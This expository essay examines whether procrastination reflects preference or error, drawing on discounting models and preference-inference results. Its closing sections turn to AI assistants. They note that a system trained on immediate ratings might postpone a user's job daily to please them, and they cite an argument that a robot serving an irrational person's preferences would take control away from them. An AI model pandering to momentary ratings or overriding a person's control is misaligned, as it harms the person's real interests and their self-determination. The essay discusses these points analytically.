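Some apparent discounting may not be a preference at all. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe a person who cares about the future exactly as much as the present but cannot picture it clearly. When this person imagines an event t days away, their impression of its utility u is right on average but noisy, with a variance of σ²t. They also know that such utilities average zero, with a variance of v. A good Bayesian trusts a vague impression less and moves the estimate towards the average. The mean estimate is

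u / (1 + (σ²/v)t)

This is the hyperbolic curve with k = σ²/v. For k to be 4, the noise in an impression of tomorrow must have four times the variance of the utilities.

Gabaix and Laibson prove that a "confused social scientist" who fitted a discounting model to this person's choices would recover the discount curve exactly and mistake it for impatience. The person's choices also reverse as events get closer, because their impressions of those events become clearer. Like a naive discounter, this person sees no reason to pay for a binding deadline.

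If this account is right, k does not measure what the person wants, and better information should reduce it. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment that taught older workers how retiring later would raise their Social Security payments. The workers' labour supply rose by four percentage points over the next year. In another study, monkeys behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10 percent per second in an abstract computer task, but showed very little discounting in a foraging task with the same timing. A fixed taste for early rewards would not explain that difference.

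The theory fits the deadline task less well, because noisy forecasts can explain why someone neglects a distant reward but not so easily why they expect the same job to be easier tomorrow. The naive agent delays because tomorrow's effort seems only a fifth as great as today's. But the job takes the same effort every day, so how unpleasant it would be today is a good guide to tomorrow. Gabaix and Laibson allow for this in an extended model, where people use an event's current value to estimate its future value. If the agent judges tomorrow's effort correctly but still underestimates the rewards, working today seems worth 0.60, as before, but working tomorrow now seems worth −1 + 7.9/9 = −0.12, so the agent starts at once.

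### Waiting without a conflict between selves

Kosowsky (2024), in *Reinterpreting Delay and Procrastination*, models delay without discounting. The agent has money, effort or some other resource to use before a deadline, and opportunities of varying quality arrive at random. The agent rationally waits for a good one and becomes less selective as time runs out. Suppose it has one job to do and gets one opportunity a day on average. Each opportunity's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent's utility equals the quality of the one it accepts. With τ days left, it should accept any quality above τ/(τ + 2). This threshold is 0.8 with eight days left, 0.5 with two and zero at the deadline.

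In Kosowsky's model, this agent procrastinates if it overestimates its eagerness. Suppose it expects an opportunity of quality q to be worth q, when it is actually worth q². With two days left, the agent expects to accept half of its opportunities but accepts only 29 percent, while the best policy would be to accept about 39 percent. It attributes the poor opportunities to bad luck and waits for better ones. It has no interest in a binding deadline, and it misjudges its eagerness rather than its future self-control.

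Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, keep the impatience but remove the conflict between selves. Their borrower's patience varies randomly from period to period. The borrower has a plan for each level of patience and follows it, but may overestimate how patient they will usually be. In the limiting case, a borrower who is certain of being patient in future but never is behaves as a fully naive present-biased agent.

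An equivalent in the deadline task is an agent that every morning gives everything after today a weight of 0.8 but expects to stop discounting tomorrow. With R = 8, it values working today at 5.40 and working tomorrow at 5.52, so it waits. A naive β–δ agent with β = 0.8 and δ = 1 makes the same choices.

Chatterjee and Garrett apply a different welfare standard to the same choices. Their borrower is a single self whose patience varies, so they judge outcomes by the patience the borrower really has. A well-known result about credit markets, from Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi, is that present-biased borrowers borrow too much and repay too late when judged by their long-run preferences. Under their standard, Chatterjee and Garrett find that consumption often comes too late rather than too early.

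In the deadline task, delay is worse by both standards when R is 8. When R is 1.2, whether the job is worth doing at all depends on the standard. Working on day one yields a gain of 0.2 when judged by the agent's long-run preferences, but a loss of 0.04 when judged by the agent's actual patience.

### Why behaviour cannot separate errors from preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observing behaviour can never settle this kind of dispute. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the rewards into behaviour and includes any biases. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the rewards and always produce that behaviour.

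In the deadline task, the discount curve could be a planning error or part of what the person wants. If it is an error, the person cares equally about every day, but the planner mistakenly multiplies utilities at delay d by 1/(1 + 4d). If it is a preference, the person cares less about later days, and the planner applies that preference correctly. Both readings include the same false prediction about tomorrow. Because they use the same equations, they predict the same choices for every reward and deadline an observer could offer.

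Observing more of a person's behaviour cannot show whether their discounting is a mistake or part of what they want, because both interpretations fit the same behaviour. More observation can separate some other explanations. For example, demand for a binding deadline can distinguish a sophisticated agent from a naive one.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result also allows much stranger readings of a last-minute finish.

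| What the person values | How the planner works | What this implies about the delay |
|---|---|---|
| All days equally, with R = 8 | Shrinks later utilities by mistake | It lost 0.8 |
| Later days less, with R = 8 | Applies each day's preferences | Each wait was right, given the plan |
| Making exactly the choices they made | Maximises immediate reward | It was perfect |
| Nothing | Ignores the rewards | It did not matter |
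| Avoiding exactly the choices they made | Picks the worst option | It was as bad as possible |

Choosing the simplest reading does not reliably pick out a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a reading's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They show that the last three readings are among the simplest, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the rewards and the planner of any sensible reading also gives one that is about as simple and fits the behaviour equally well.

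They also argue that any sensible reading must be much more complicated than the strange ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. This is a conjecture, and the deadline task gives some reason to doubt it, because a hyperbolic formula with a few numbers might be the shortest description of what someone would do under every possible reward and deadline. Even so, simplicity would not show whether the discount curve is part of the rewards or part of the planner.

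The later post *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more simply that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does. In the case of procrastination, the behaviour doesn't show whether the person endorses the discounting.

### Whether modest assumptions are enough

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few assumptions about people, combined with enough data, will be sufficient to tell errors from preferences. Shah and colleagues tried one such assumption, that people plan nearly optimally. It rules out the explanation that a person always picks the worst option, but it also favours treating discounting as a preference, since that makes the person's choices look better. The more harm a bias does, the more strongly the assumption favours treating it as a preference. It would lead us to infer that Fred, the smoker who keeps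 trying to quit, wants to smoke.

We could instead assume that what people want from a job does not change just because the date does. Preference reversals would then count as errors, and the long-run standard would follow. This assumption seems reasonable for a dull form that takes an hour on any day, but less convincing when the person is exhausted today and needs to rest.

A third option is to believe people about what they regret. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Still, if someone says before, during and after a job that they wish they had started earlier, we have good reason to treat the delay as a mistake. Modest assumptions can settle ordinary cases like this one, although we cannot work out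 from completion dates which assumptions to make.

It may also help to know how someone reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls a bet by Bob, whose confident play suggests that his hand is even better. She may want his money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will beat her. She makes the same call either way, but her reasoning would show what she wants. Similarly, a procrastinator who can't picture the benefit of finishing differs from one who pictures it clearly and still prefers an evening off. An observer would need to know what the person's thoughts mean, which is also hard to tell from outside.

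### Asking before the temptation arrives

An observer can learn more by asking people to choose which options they will have later. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, studies a person who first chooses a menu and later chooses an item from it under temptation. Milli proves that an observer who ignores temptation and treats the person as rational cannot recover the preferences the person had before being tempted. But if the person is sophisticated, the observer can recover those preferences by asking which of two menus the person prefers. Someone who prefers a menu with only the café to one with both the café and the doughnut shop reveals that the doughnuts are a temptation.

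The number of comparisons needed for n items grows in proportion to n² log n, or n log n for an approximate answer. The method depends on people foreseeing their own temptation. A naive procrastinator would see no benefit in a shorter menu, so the observer would learn little about the person most likely to finish at the last minute.

Milli also considers social media, where clicks and replies are unreliable signs of what people value. Milli tested a method on Twitter that uses one strong signal, such as a user clicking "don't show me this", to interpret the user's other behaviour. A deadline assistant could use a request such as "don't let me leave this until the last week" in the same way. It would still have to assume that the request is a better guide to the person's wishes than the delay that follows.

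### When to remind, bind or leave alone

A system that acts on these estimates has to adopt some welfare standard, even if nobody states it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns that training AI on people's immediate ratings assumes what they prefer in the moment will benefit them over time. A naive procrastinator might give high ratings to an assistant that postponed the job every day. Users can try to steer such a system towards what they really want, but *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) finds that this is worthwhile only if they plan far enough ahead.

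*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) considers AI systems whose operators have a legal duty of loyalty and care, as lawyers and investment advisers do. It distinguishes following a client's instructions from serving the client's best interests. If the agent asked every morning to move the job to the next day, an assistant that only followed instructions would comply eight times. Benthall and Shekman suggest that an adviser might instead learn a client's rewards by assuming one level of patience, then give advice that assumes the same rewards but more patience.

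In the deadline task, that would mean estimating R with k = 4, then recommending the best day with k = 0. If the adviser uses the wrong discount rate in the first step, it will wrongly infer indifference from delay, as the Optimal model does.

Serving someone's best interests can also justify controlling them too much. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. They acknowledge that their model does not yet include self-determination.

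Even if we ignore the value of making one's own choices, the case for a system making the person work depends on whether we judge the outcome with or without discounting. In the hand count, 16 combinations of reward and discount rate remain after eight waits. Averaged over these, making the person work on day nine would produce a gain of 0.12 without discounting, but a loss of 0.56 by the person's preferences that day.

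It therefore makes sense to start with help that is useful under either standard. An ordinary reminder helps someone who has forgotten the job, and someone who doesn't want to do it can ignore it. A naive procrastinator needs different information, such as that they have planned to start "tomorrow" four times without doing so. If the agent with k = 4 and R = 8 heard this on day five and became sophisticated, it would work that day and save 0.4. Such a message corrects a belief without overriding a preference. For someone who underestimates the reward because it is hard to picture, a clear description of it may work better.

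A binding deadline is easiest to justify when the person asks for it in advance. On day one, a sophisticated agent with k = 4 and R = 3 would value a commitment to work on day two at 0.12. On day two it would want to be released, because working that day would be worth −0.42. A system that held the agent to the commitment would put its earlier preference ahead of its later one, but the agent would have chosen the commitment knowing that it would later want to be released.

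Imposing a deadline on someone who has not asked for one is riskier. A day-one deadline would save the naive agent with R = 8 from losing 0.8. But the patient person who waits for a quiet day would lose 0.51 on average, because nine times out of ten they would have to do the job on a busy day. If these were the only two possibilities, the deadline would help on average only if the person were more than 39 percent likely to be naive. Completion dates alone may not be enough to establish that, so the system should first ask the person how busy they have been.
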